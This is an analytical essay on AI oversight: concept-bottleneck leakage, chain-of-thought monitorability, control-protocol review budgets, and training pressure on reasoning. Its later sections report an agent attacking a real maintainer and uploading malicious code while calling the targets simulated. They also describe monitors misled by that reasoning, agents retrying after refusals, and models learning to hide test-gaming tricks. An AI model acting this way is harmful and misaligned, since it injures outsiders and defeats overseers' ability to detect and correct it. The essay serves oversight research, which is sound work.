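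Joint training would produce such a code because the code lowers the total loss. The usual concept loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the truth, so lowering "tail" from 0.98 to 0.95 on a picture of a cat raises that loss by 0.031. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for birds, which would reduce the increase to 0.0003. Knowing that the animal is a cat, instead of guessing between two species, lowers the other part of the loss by up to 0.69. Even with λ at 1, that reduction would be up to about 22 times the increase. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the total loss, so the code can arise without anyone intending it.

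### Demonstrations of leakage

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage by reducing the knee model from ten concepts to one. A model that depended on its concepts should do much worse after this change, but the jointly trained models did only slightly worse. Their error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on which concept was left, compared with 0.42 for all ten. A predictor given the true value of the same single concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. The one number passed to *f* therefore contained far more information about the grade than the concept itself. Independent and sequential models had errors close to those of the predictor given the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only version that works as intended.

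Sequential training leaks information too, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using data that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two judgments. Because the correct answer to both was always no, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

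A concept score reflects how far an image lies from the network's boundary between yes and no. Different digits lie at different distances from that boundary, so they get different scores even though the right answer for all of them is no. The first network's training did not reward it for passing on this information. The information leaked because the network reported a fine-grained number where a yes or no was meant. A developer therefore can't rule out leakage by showing that the system had no incentive to hide information.

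Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a model with a missing concept. It had to predict whether at least two of three hidden quantities were positive, but had concepts for only two of them. The signs of those two determine the answer only half the time, so a model using only those signs would score 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so information about the third quantity must have reached its second part through the values labelled as the other two.

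Havasi and colleagues measured the effect on the bird photographs. A joint model with λ at 0.01 named 82.1% of species correctly but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of the photographs. This test is strict, because a model with 97% accuracy on each concept and unrelated mistakes would pass it about 3% of the time, but independently trained models still passed it 48.1% of the time. Corrections also stopped helping sequential and joint models. They still named the wrong species when given the true value of every concept, because the corrections erased the information in the decimals that these models relied on.

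### Two measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) turned these observations into two scores in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. The concepts-task leakage score measures surplus information about the final answer, and the interconcept leakage score measures surplus information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the two conditions in terms of mutual information. Let *C*ᵢ be the true value of concept *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ the value that the model passes on, and *Y* the correct final answer. Then there is

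- concepts-task leakage if I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > I(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)
- interconcept leakage if I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > I(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) for some other concept *j*.

In the digit experiment, the true answers to "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?" contain zero bits about whether a digit is odd. Predicting this with 69% accuracy when half the digits are odd requires the two scores together to contain at least 0.11 bits about it, all of which is leakage.

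Parisini and colleagues found that their scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. This is useful because a developer can estimate the scores before anyone relies on the corrections. They also examined concept embedding models, a popular variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers to recover lost accuracy. These models leak information about the task by design, and the study found that they also leak information between concepts.

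The earlier experiments point to several causes of leakage. Decimals make it possible, and joint training with a small λ rewards it. A missing concept increases the reward, because *f* then needs information that accurate concept values don't contain. Havasi and colleagues add that most models predict each concept separately, so they can't represent the fact that an animal with scales won't have fur, and *f* has to recover such connections from the decimals.

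Both scores are averages, so they can miss a rare but serious leak, such as a hidden code that the model uses in one case out of 10,000. Mutual information is also hard to estimate when the values a model passes on are long lists of numbers.

### Correct concepts from the wrong part of the picture

A concept value can be correct and carry no extra information, yet still mislead the reviewer about which parts of the image the model used. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced each concept in the bird models. "Wing pattern" depended on the entire bird, and "leg color" didn't depend on the leg. They warned that the mapping methods might be responsible for these results.

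Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by blacking out parts of the photographs. Covering the body part that a concept describes changed the concept's predicted value by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for covering an unrelated part. When a bird's tail was covered, the model still gave the tail colour, inferring it from the head and body.

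The way researchers prepare the bird data may encourage this. To remove noise from the labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values by majority vote, so if most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. A network can recognize the species first and infer the concept values from it, which reverses the order of reasoning the design is supposed to show.

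This does little harm as long as birds have the expected tails. But a model that checks invoices might learn to infer the concept "the account belongs to an approved supplier" from the invoice's layout and whether the amount is typical. It would be right about nearly every ordinary invoice but wrong about a careful forgery, which the check is meant to catch.

In pictures of simple triangles and squares, Raman and colleagues searched for the change outside a concept's own region that would shift its value most. On average, these changes moved the value by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks did worse because of their depth, not their number of weights. These are tiny networks under deliberate attack, so the numbers don't carry over to large models, but the trend is discouraging. More varied training data helped against ordinary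 variation. Once the models had seen half of the available combinations of concepts, swapping in another real picture with the same value for a concept shifted the prediction by only 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the birds.

### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to round each value to yes or no before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the answer. Models that passed on decimals were highly accurate, which only leakage can explain. With yes-or-no values, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%.

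Havasi and colleagues compared several versions on the bird photographs, where the 112 concepts are enough to identify every species.

| Version | Correct species | All 112 concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Decimals, joint training, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Decimals, independent training | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Yes or no | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Yes or no, each concept predicted with knowledge of the earlier ones | 81.7% | 81.4% |

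The comparison isn't exact, because the yes-or-no versions had a larger second part. The first two rows are still worrying. The two models' concepts were equally accurate, but the model with the smaller λ was 7 points more accurate at naming species, probably with help from the decimals. A reviewer who checked the concepts against the photographs would have had no reason to trust one model less than the other.

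Raising λ is the simplest way to penalize leakage, and those 7 points indicate how much performance it sacrifices. It also doesn't reliably prevent leakage, since the one-concept knee models of Margeloiu and colleagues leaked heavily with λ at 1. Concept whitening instead trains the concept values to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues found that it still leaked, because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other. For instance, a number equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely. Mahinpei and colleagues recommended penalizing mutual information directly.

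In the last row of the table, the loss in accuracy has shrunk to one point. Havasi and colleagues achieved this by predicting the concepts one after another, so that a model that has predicted fur can use that prediction when it predicts scales. By their timings, training this version on birds took about five times as long as training a model with decimals.

Yes-or-no values can still carry a code. In principle, 112 of them can carry 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6. If both parts were trained together, *g* could learn to misreport eight minor concepts in a pattern that spelled out the species. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. But a person who looks at the photograph can notice that a bird reported to have red legs doesn't have them, but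 not that 0.9731 should have been 0.9702. Rounding therefore helps a reviewer who checks at least some of the concepts much more than one who takes them on trust.

All of these figures assume a complete list of concepts. When concepts are missing, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, which in the bird model consists of 100 additional unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns by itself. This restored accuracy to the level of the leaky models while keeping the named concepts free of leakage. Corrections still worked in these tests, although Koh and colleagues had worried that such a channel would make them useless.

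With a side channel, the named concepts are no longer a cut. To show how much the model depends on the unnamed values, Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score:

*C* = I(*y*; *c*) / I(*y*; *c*, *x*)

This score is the share of the available information about the answer *y* that the named concepts *c* contain, where *x* is the image. A score of 1 means that the image adds no information about *y* beyond what the concepts contain. The model can also predict with the side channel switched off. A reviewer could run it both ways and look closely at the cases where the answers differ, since in the rest the named concepts were enough to produce the same answer.

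### Is some leakage benign?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat leakage as a defect to eliminate. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can predict every concept a future task will need, so concept lists are usually incomplete. A model that must recognize reptiles but has no concept for scales has to get that information some other way or be inaccurate, and people won't use an inaccurate model even if it is easy to understand.

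On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the leaked part contains all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack. The second, localization, is that the model's information about each named concept sits in the component a person changes when correcting that concept, so that the correction has its proper effect and leaves the rest alone. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalizes wrong answers given after every concept is set to its true value. This term directly rewards sufficiency. Localization is supposed to follow from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions, a hypothesis with some experimental support.

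The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers in its bottleneck named 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. Its concepts were about as accurate as the other model's, and correcting them improved its answers. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra term in the loss, only 2.0 were the same.

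This is a good argument that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless, and it may be enough for someone who wants help identifying birds. It isn't enough for oversight, because an overseer needs to know whether the system can make a consequential choice for reasons that don't appear in the concepts, and sufficiency requires that it can. The 26 points of extra accuracy mean that the unlabelled numbers decided the outcome for roughly a quarter of the photographs. The agreement about the largest weights doesn't change this, because hundreds of small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

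Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user of a leaky model can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, but replies that the same is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. That seems wrong for models that pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Such a model may lack relevant concepts, but its answer depends only on values the reviewer can see, so the reviewer can work out what it will do in every case. The paper also leaves the safety objections unanswered. It accepts as legitimate the concern that models may exploit accidental patterns through leaked information, but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

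Still, few organizations would accept a model that is right 48% of the time to get a bottleneck without leakage when one that is right 73% of the time is available. If overseers insist on no leakage at all, developers may well choose a network with no concept bottleneck. A labelled side channel with a published completeness score looks like a better compromise than either, at least where mistakes do little harm.

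### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Early attempts to apply concept bottlenecks to text were small. One used GPT-4 to label the concepts in each passage, which took several queries per passage and limited the experiments to 250 samples from each dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) didn't use GPT-4 labels and handled classification datasets of more than 500,000 samples. It also extended the design from classifying text to writing it.

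Concept bottlenecks suit classification well. A model can sort restaurant reviews into good and bad using concepts such as "praises the staff" and "complains about the price", and a person can check these against the review. Writing through a bottleneck is much harder, because no list of such concepts determines whether the next word should be "Tuesday" or "Wednesday". A model that writes fluently must therefore either have a concept for practically every word, in which case the list explains little, or get the remaining information through a side channel that bypasses the concepts. Writing also produces more values for a person to check. If 112 concept values change with every token, a 500-token answer comes with 56,000 values.

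Espinosa Zarlenga expects that concept lists taken from large general-purpose models will always be incomplete, and sees controlled leakage as the way to scale up concept bottlenecks. This may let people steer models through named concepts, but it won't create a chokepoint, because the named concepts would not capture most of the information that determines the text.

*Chat-CBM* (2025) instead uses a language model as the second part of an image classifier, where it predicts the label from the concepts. The developers don't train the language model for the task. This helps oversight because a frozen model, unlike a jointly trained one, has had no chance to learn a private code from the part that supplies its concepts. On a dataset of blood-cell images, standard concept models were very accurate but didn't respond properly to corrections, a sign of severe leakage. *Chat-CBM* did respond, and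 was more accurate than models limited to yes-or-no concepts. On datasets without human concept labels, it was less accurate than two rival methods when all the training data was available, which the paper attributes largely to noisy, automatically generated concepts.

The design works best when people have already agreed on which facts should decide the outcome. Koh and colleagues make this point about medicine, where doctors grade arthritis by a standard set of signs. A company could set up its payment approvals the same way. A model would answer ten yes-or-no questions about each invoice, and a rule written by the accounts department would use the answers to approve or refuse payment. The model and the rule could not develop a hidden code, because the rule is fixed. The model could still answer a question wrongly, but an accountant could catch the error by checking the invoice.

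An agent that writes software has no such list. A developer could add the concept "contains a deliberate weakness", but the reviewer could confirm its value only by reading the program and finding the weakness, which is the work the bottleneck was meant to save.

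## Whether a reviewer can tell what is going on

An accountant can check ten yes-or-no answers against an invoice in a couple of minutes. Checking a model's reasoning about a large program takes much longer, even when the model has hidden nothing, because the reviewer has to understand the program too. The argument for relying on a chokepoint holds only if the reviewer will recognise what matters in the information that passes through it openly. Tests of the system alone can't establish this, because it depends as much on the reviewer as on the system.

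### Four properties of written reasoning

People often assume that if they can read a model's reasoning, they can monitor the model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four properties that this assumption runs together:

- Visibility: an observer can see the reasoning.
- Faithfulness: the reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.
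- Monitorability: a particular reviewer can detect a particular behaviour in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the commonest answer.
- Localizability: researchers can find a compact part of the model's internals that controls the behaviour, so that changing this part changes the behaviour predictably.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but writes that her income is too low. Its reasoning is visible but not faithful. A reviewer could still detect the bias by comparing decisions across postcodes. Another model might faithfully write down the formula it used, but if spotting a mistake in the formula takes specialist knowledge, most reviewers will miss it.

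A model's reasoning may also be only partly visible. Some companies release only a summary, and Li and colleagues point out that a summary can leave out hesitations and self-corrections, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

Faithfulness is harder to test, because reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match a test to each. A model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. Researchers can test for this by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, cites such an experiment, in which models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of cases. A model may also need the extra tokens for computation while the words themselves mean little, which researchers can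 test by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Finally, a model may hide information in its choice of words. If its performance drops when someone paraphrases the reasoning, the model was relying partly on the exact wording.

Other measurements use only the text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contained everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored well in October 2025. Emmons and colleagues warn that these ratings don't replace stress tests of models trying to evade a reviewer.

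Davies and Bearman want developers to publish separate figures for how often the reviewer catches harmful behaviour and for how much reading the chain of thought helps compared with reading the actions alone. These are two of the five indicators they propose. They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026 and found that each indicator was reported by at least one company, but no company reported all five.

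### A jury that had the right answer

In their first case study, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, whether pieces of code had a security flaw, what kind it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses. Each juror saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jurors' majority votes determined whether an analysis counted as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

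The jury matched the human verdict on 42% of 59 analyses. Since 53% of the analyses were correct, a jury that always said "correct" would have done better.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on two larger models. Across all three models, people had judged 34 analyses incorrect. The jury called four of these incorrect, 27 partly correct and three correct. It also called 18 of the 102 correct analyses incorrect, so it was more likely to call an analysis incorrect when it was correct (18%) than when it was wrong (12%).

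One of the errors concerned a program in C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a null character. DeepSeek-14B wrote that extra null characters inside the text would make the program underestimate the text's length, reserve too little memory and then write past the end. The explanation was coherent and used the right vocabulary, and the jury accepted it unanimously. But its central claim was false, because the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it, so the copy fits.

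Unfaithful reasoning can't explain the jury's failure, because judging an analysis against a reference answer doesn't require knowing how the model produced it. Li and colleagues also found some evidence, though statistically borderline, that the written reasoning was connected to the model's computation. They located a direction in the model's internal numbers associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing it changed the verdict in 15 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions.

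The 42% shouldn't be taken as a typical score for an AI reviewer, because Li and colleagues deliberately included a disproportionate number of cases that a monitor gets wrong. The human verdicts were also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two people agreed at 0.56, while the jury agreed with either of them at only about 0.15. The jury scored somewhat better, 66%, on the easier task of separating correct analyses from all the others, and a jury drawn from three companies' models scored 71%. When stricter instructions required jurors to quote evidence from the code, the jury called almost nothing correct. The instructions could make the jury more lenient or more severe, but not much better at telling good analyses from bad ones.

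### A reviewer that didn't need the reasoning

The second case study had the opposite result. Li and colleagues gave the same model multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding that a Stanford professor thought a particular wrong option was correct. When asked about a speech by Pope Urban II that mentioned Jerusalem, the model correctly chose pilgrimage. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was the rebuilding of trade routes, the model switched to that answer.

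A reviewer model, GPT-5.4, saw the question, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. It classified all 22 test cases correctly. The hint had swayed the model in 11 of them and hadn't in the other 11. However, the swayed answers always matched the professor's option and the others always matched the answer key, so a one-line program that compared answers would also have scored 22 out of 22. The test therefore doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

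It doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful either. The model mentioned the professor in 73% of the traces Li and colleagues examined, but a trace can mention a hint without describing how it affected the answer. They also tried seven ways of locating the hint's effect inside the network. They copied internal numbers from a run without the hint into a run with it and checked whether the preference for the correct answer returned. None isolated a compact mechanism. The effect may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

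Li and colleagues describe a university that wants to use this model as a tutor. This evidence supports using the reviewer to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the model's reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer.

### Missing information and misjudged information

Anwar and colleagues show that the two parts of a reviewer's shortfall add up. If *G* is the information gap (misjudging what the model will do) and *E* the elicitation error (misjudging the behaviour itself), then

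accuracy lost ≤ √(2(*G* + *E*))

Both quantities measure how far the reviewer's probabilities are from the right ones. The security jury saw the final answer and didn't have to predict it from the reasoning, so it had no information gap, and its whole shortfall was elicitation error.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. An operator can reduce the information gap by choosing a reviewer that is more like the monitored model, or by training the reviewer on examples of that model's reasoning together with what it did next. To reduce elicitation error, the operator needs a more capable reviewer, more computation for each review, or better ways to elicit the reviewer's judgment. Giving the reviewer tools can also help. In the null-character case, running the program would have shown the juror that nothing overflowed.

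An operator who misdiagnoses the problem can waste a lot of effort. Training a model to write longer and more explicit reasoning won't help a jury that can't tell when an explanation is wrong.

### How Mythos 5 justified its actions

The security jury accepted honest mistakes about code. A reviewer may also face reasoning biased towards whatever lets the model continue its task, as Claude Mythos 5's was during the AISI incident of July 2026. While the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, it wrote that the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the exercise, was a simulated "persona" within it.

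*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, AISI, October 2026) examines whether the model had good grounds for this. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and the internet connection was live. They either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

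After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

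When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that didn't support its conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of these reasons. The most common, found in 90% of the answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI agent. Plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Another was that an exercise must have a solution, so this route must be the intended one. That assumes the situation is an exercise, which is what it was supposed to prove. Some answers cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although the model came out in June 2026.

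All the invalid reasons supported concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable models from the same company did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues call it a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a task continue. They had no access to the training process, so they consider the evidence for this cause indirect.

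Anthropic found the same bias in a separate incident, when Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Other copies of the model shown a single tool result without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. The evidence was therefore easy enough to interpret for a reader who had not been following the model's account of events.

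The investigation's follow-up tests took place in simulations, where a model that says its surroundings are simulated is right. This limitation is hard to avoid, and it is why Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But Mythos 5.1 was also much more likely to suspect it was in an alignment test, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

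### How the justifications affect a reviewer

A reviewer who searches a chain of thought for signs of bad intent may find nothing in a case like this. In runs where they continued the attack, the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested wrote explicitly about possible harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. When they did, they often added that the people or systems involved were simulated.

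Anthropic measured the effect by running one of its monitors on the record of the software-library incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the record included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it did not. The reasoning included statements that the model was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted.

Even a faithful chain of thought could have misled the reviewer. If Mythos 5 really had come to believe that its targets were simulated, its chain of thought would have accurately reported that false belief. Anthropic has weak evidence from the model's internals that Mythos 5 sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state warranted.

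Hiding the reasoning from the reviewer isn't a general remedy. In another incident Anthropic studied, an internal research model broke into outside systems, and the monitor would have caught it mainly because the model's reasoning described the harm. The actions alone didn't look harmful enough. OpenAI likewise found in 2025 that a monitor caught cheating far more effectively when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

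An operator could run the reviewer twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and follow up on the more suspicious verdict. That would have helped in both of Anthropic's cases. But it takes more compute and can raise up to twice as many false alarms, a serious drawback when harmful actions are rare.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

A control protocol aims to keep harm low even if an untrusted model is trying to cause it. A trusted reviewer, often a less capable model, checks the untrusted model's work, and people with limited time examine the cases that seem most suspicious. The operator can block or replace suspicious work.

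Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer catches 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Each day it produces

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true flags
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false flags.

Only about one flag in 1,050 is real, even though the reviewer's error rates look good. If a person needs five minutes per flag, checking them all takes more than 800 hours a day, which would require over 100 full-time staff.

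If the company's human reviewers can check only 100 flags a day and the flags are picked at random, they will find one harmful action every 10 or 11 days on average. About 100 harmful actions will have taken place in that time.

The company can do much better if the reviewer gives each action a suspicion score and people check the highest-scoring actions first. How much better depends on how the scores are distributed. For example, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width. Given the error rates above, the centres of the curves are about four standard deviations apart, and the 100 highest-scoring actions include about six of the 10 harmful ones.

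That estimate depends on how the most suspicious-looking harmless actions score, and real scores may not follow a bell curve. If the company's own security team runs 500 legitimate break-in tests a day, and all of them score higher than the harmful actions, the top 100 will contain nothing harmful. The company would have to identify those tests in some other way, for instance by registering them in advance.

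It could also have a second AI reviewer examine every flag. If this reviewer has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it cuts the 10,000 false flags to about 100 and keeps nine of the true ones. People can then examine nearly all the remaining flags.

| How the company uses its 100 human reviews | Harmful actions found per day, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| On actions picked at random | 0.001 |
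| On flags picked at random | 0.09 |
| On the actions with the highest scores | about 6 |
| On flags that a second, independent reviewer also raised | about 8 |

The weak point in the last row is the reviewers' independence. Two reviewers that read the same persuasive chain of thought are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, a second copy of Anthropic's monitor would probably have accepted the simulation story too. A second reviewer that sees only the actions, or only the tool results, is more likely to catch what the first one missed.

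A lower false alarm rate helps much more than a higher detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 99% adds 0.4 true flags a day to a total of 10,000 flags. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.01% reduces the total to about 110, and reviewers who check 100 of those flags find between eight and nine of the harmful actions.

### Review budgets in practice

Some real systems raise far fewer alerts than the one in the example. In 2026 OpenAI described five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor examined tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. That is roughly seven a day, which a small team can handle. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is reassuring, but employees can report only what they notice, so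 it is weak evidence that the monitor catches harm that is hard to see.

A deliberately broad first filter leaves far more to review. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, the first scan covered 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed only about 2% of them, or 9.2 million. People would still have needed about 770,000 hours to read those at five minutes each.

An operator can't easily find out how many harmful actions its reviewer misses. In the example, reviewing 100 randomly chosen actions a day would turn up a harmful one about once every three years. The practical alternative is to plant test cases and count how many the reviewer catches, but this measures the reviewer's performance only on the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

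The timing of the review matters too. If the company holds every flagged action until a person approves it, then in the example it would hold 10,000 actions a day and reviewers could decide on only 100 of them. Within a week nearly 70,000 actions would be waiting, almost all of them harmless. The company could instead refuse flagged actions automatically. That would stop 9.5 of the 10 harmful actions without human review, but it would also block 1% of everything the company's agents try to do.

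An agent can respond to a refusal by trying again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three does is 14%. Anthropic's coding product has an automatic check that can refuse an agent's actions, and it would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the software-library incident. In a limited number of reruns, the model often tried something similar and was refused again. After three refusals in a row, the product asks the user what to do. This is a sensible use of scarce human attention, because three refusals in a row are much stronger evidence of trouble than one.

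### When the system outgrows its reviewer

These calculations assume that the reviewer's error rates stay the same, but a reviewer that works well on one model may do worse on the next. Anthropic's monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model than Mythos 5, whose reasoning misled it. The same monitor flagged half of the actions once the reasoning was removed, so the gap in capability wasn't the whole problem. Still, a more capable system can usually write more convincing explanations, and fewer reviewers will understand its work well enough to dispute them.

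It may also become harder to notice that a reviewer is falling behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better aligned. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to. Fewer flags could mean that Astra behaves better, that it reveals less, or both. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

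The usual reply is that checking can be easier than doing. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that they are 89 and 97. If oversight works the same way, a reviewer can be much weaker than the system it checks. There is some evidence for this from OpenAI, which found in 2025 that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the reasoning of a more advanced model, as The Decoder reported. When a model writes "Let's hack", the reviewer only has to understand the sentence, but finding a bug that the model had planted in 10,000 lines of new code would be much harder.

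That advantage depends on the model being candid. Otherwise, the difficulty of the check depends on what the reviewer has to establish. A reviewer can confirm that a program has a particular flaw by running an attack that exploits it, but confirming that it has no deliberate flaw requires ruling out every possible one, the kind of negative requirement that worried Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. A reviewer at a chokepoint usually has the second task, and for a large program it can take as much skill as writing the program did.

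More capable reviewers would help, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better than the jury they tested. They add that once a reviewer may be better than human experts, its agreement with human verdicts no longer shows that it is right. Developers would then need other evidence, such as whether a reported attack works when somebody runs it.

An operator can also require the system to submit each piece of work with something that a weak reviewer can check, such as a formal proof that a small program can verify, and reject anything without it. This suits a sorting routine or a payment rule, where people can state exactly what the result must satisfy. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for a research plan or a hiring decision, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the system's reasons are good.

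## How training changes what crosses the interface

A reviewer who can judge a model's written reasons today may see quite different ones after more training. Training adjusts the weights that produce both the model's actions and its written reasoning, and it can change one without the other. Developers who reward a model for how its reasoning looks can easily end up with reasoning that no longer matches its actions.

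### How a penalty can hide a shortcut without stopping it

Suppose a model has to repair a program and earns one point if the program passes its tests. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time. The model has found a trick that makes the tests pass every time without repairing anything, and it usually mentions the trick in its chain of thought. The developer therefore adds a reviewer that reads the reasoning and takes away one point whenever it mentions the trick.

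| What the model does | Average points without the penalty | Average points with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Uses the trick and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the trick and doesn't mention it | 1 | 1 |

The penalty makes an honest repair earn more than an openly described trick, as the developer wanted. But a trick the model doesn't mention still earns the most, and a model that already uses the trick only has to leave out a sentence or two. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries, so a model that always mentioned its tricks might learn to make honest repairs instead. Most models probably leave out the mention occasionally, though, and training can then reinforce the omission.

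The penalty would work if the reviewer could recognise the trick in the program itself, because the model would then also lose the point when it used the trick without mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers want to read the reasoning largely because they often can't recognise such tricks from the program alone.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed the effect in 2025 with a coding agent that had to make partly written software pass its tests. They penalised the agent for reasoning about ways to subvert the tests. They concluded, in a passage quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that this kind of training may improve performance for a while but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent. They advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of their leading models.

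### Direct, indirect and selection pressure

Grading the reasoning is direct pressure, but training can also change the reasoning when no grader reads it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model reads a prompt *x*, writes reasoning *r* and takes an action *a*, and a grader gives a reward *R*. The algorithm then moves the weights in the direction

*R* × [∇ log *p*(*r* | *x*) + ∇ log *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*)]

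The first term in the brackets is the change that makes this reasoning more likely after this prompt. The second is the change that makes this action more likely after this reasoning.

Under direct pressure, the reward *R* depends on the reasoning *r*. Under indirect pressure, the grader sees only the action *a*, but *R* still multiplies both terms, so the algorithm reinforces whatever reasoning came before a well-rated action. A developer could delete the first term, but the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, so a model trained to give reassuring answers may also start to reason in a reassuring style. Researchers have already observed this effect, called spillover, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

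Selection pressure comes from the developer's choices between training runs. If a company trains 16 versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning worries its reviewer least, it favours models that look good to the reviewer, even though no algorithm rewarded any of them for that reasoning. This pressure is weak, since a choice among 16 versions provides only four bits of information, whereas reinforcement learning may use millions of graded attempts.

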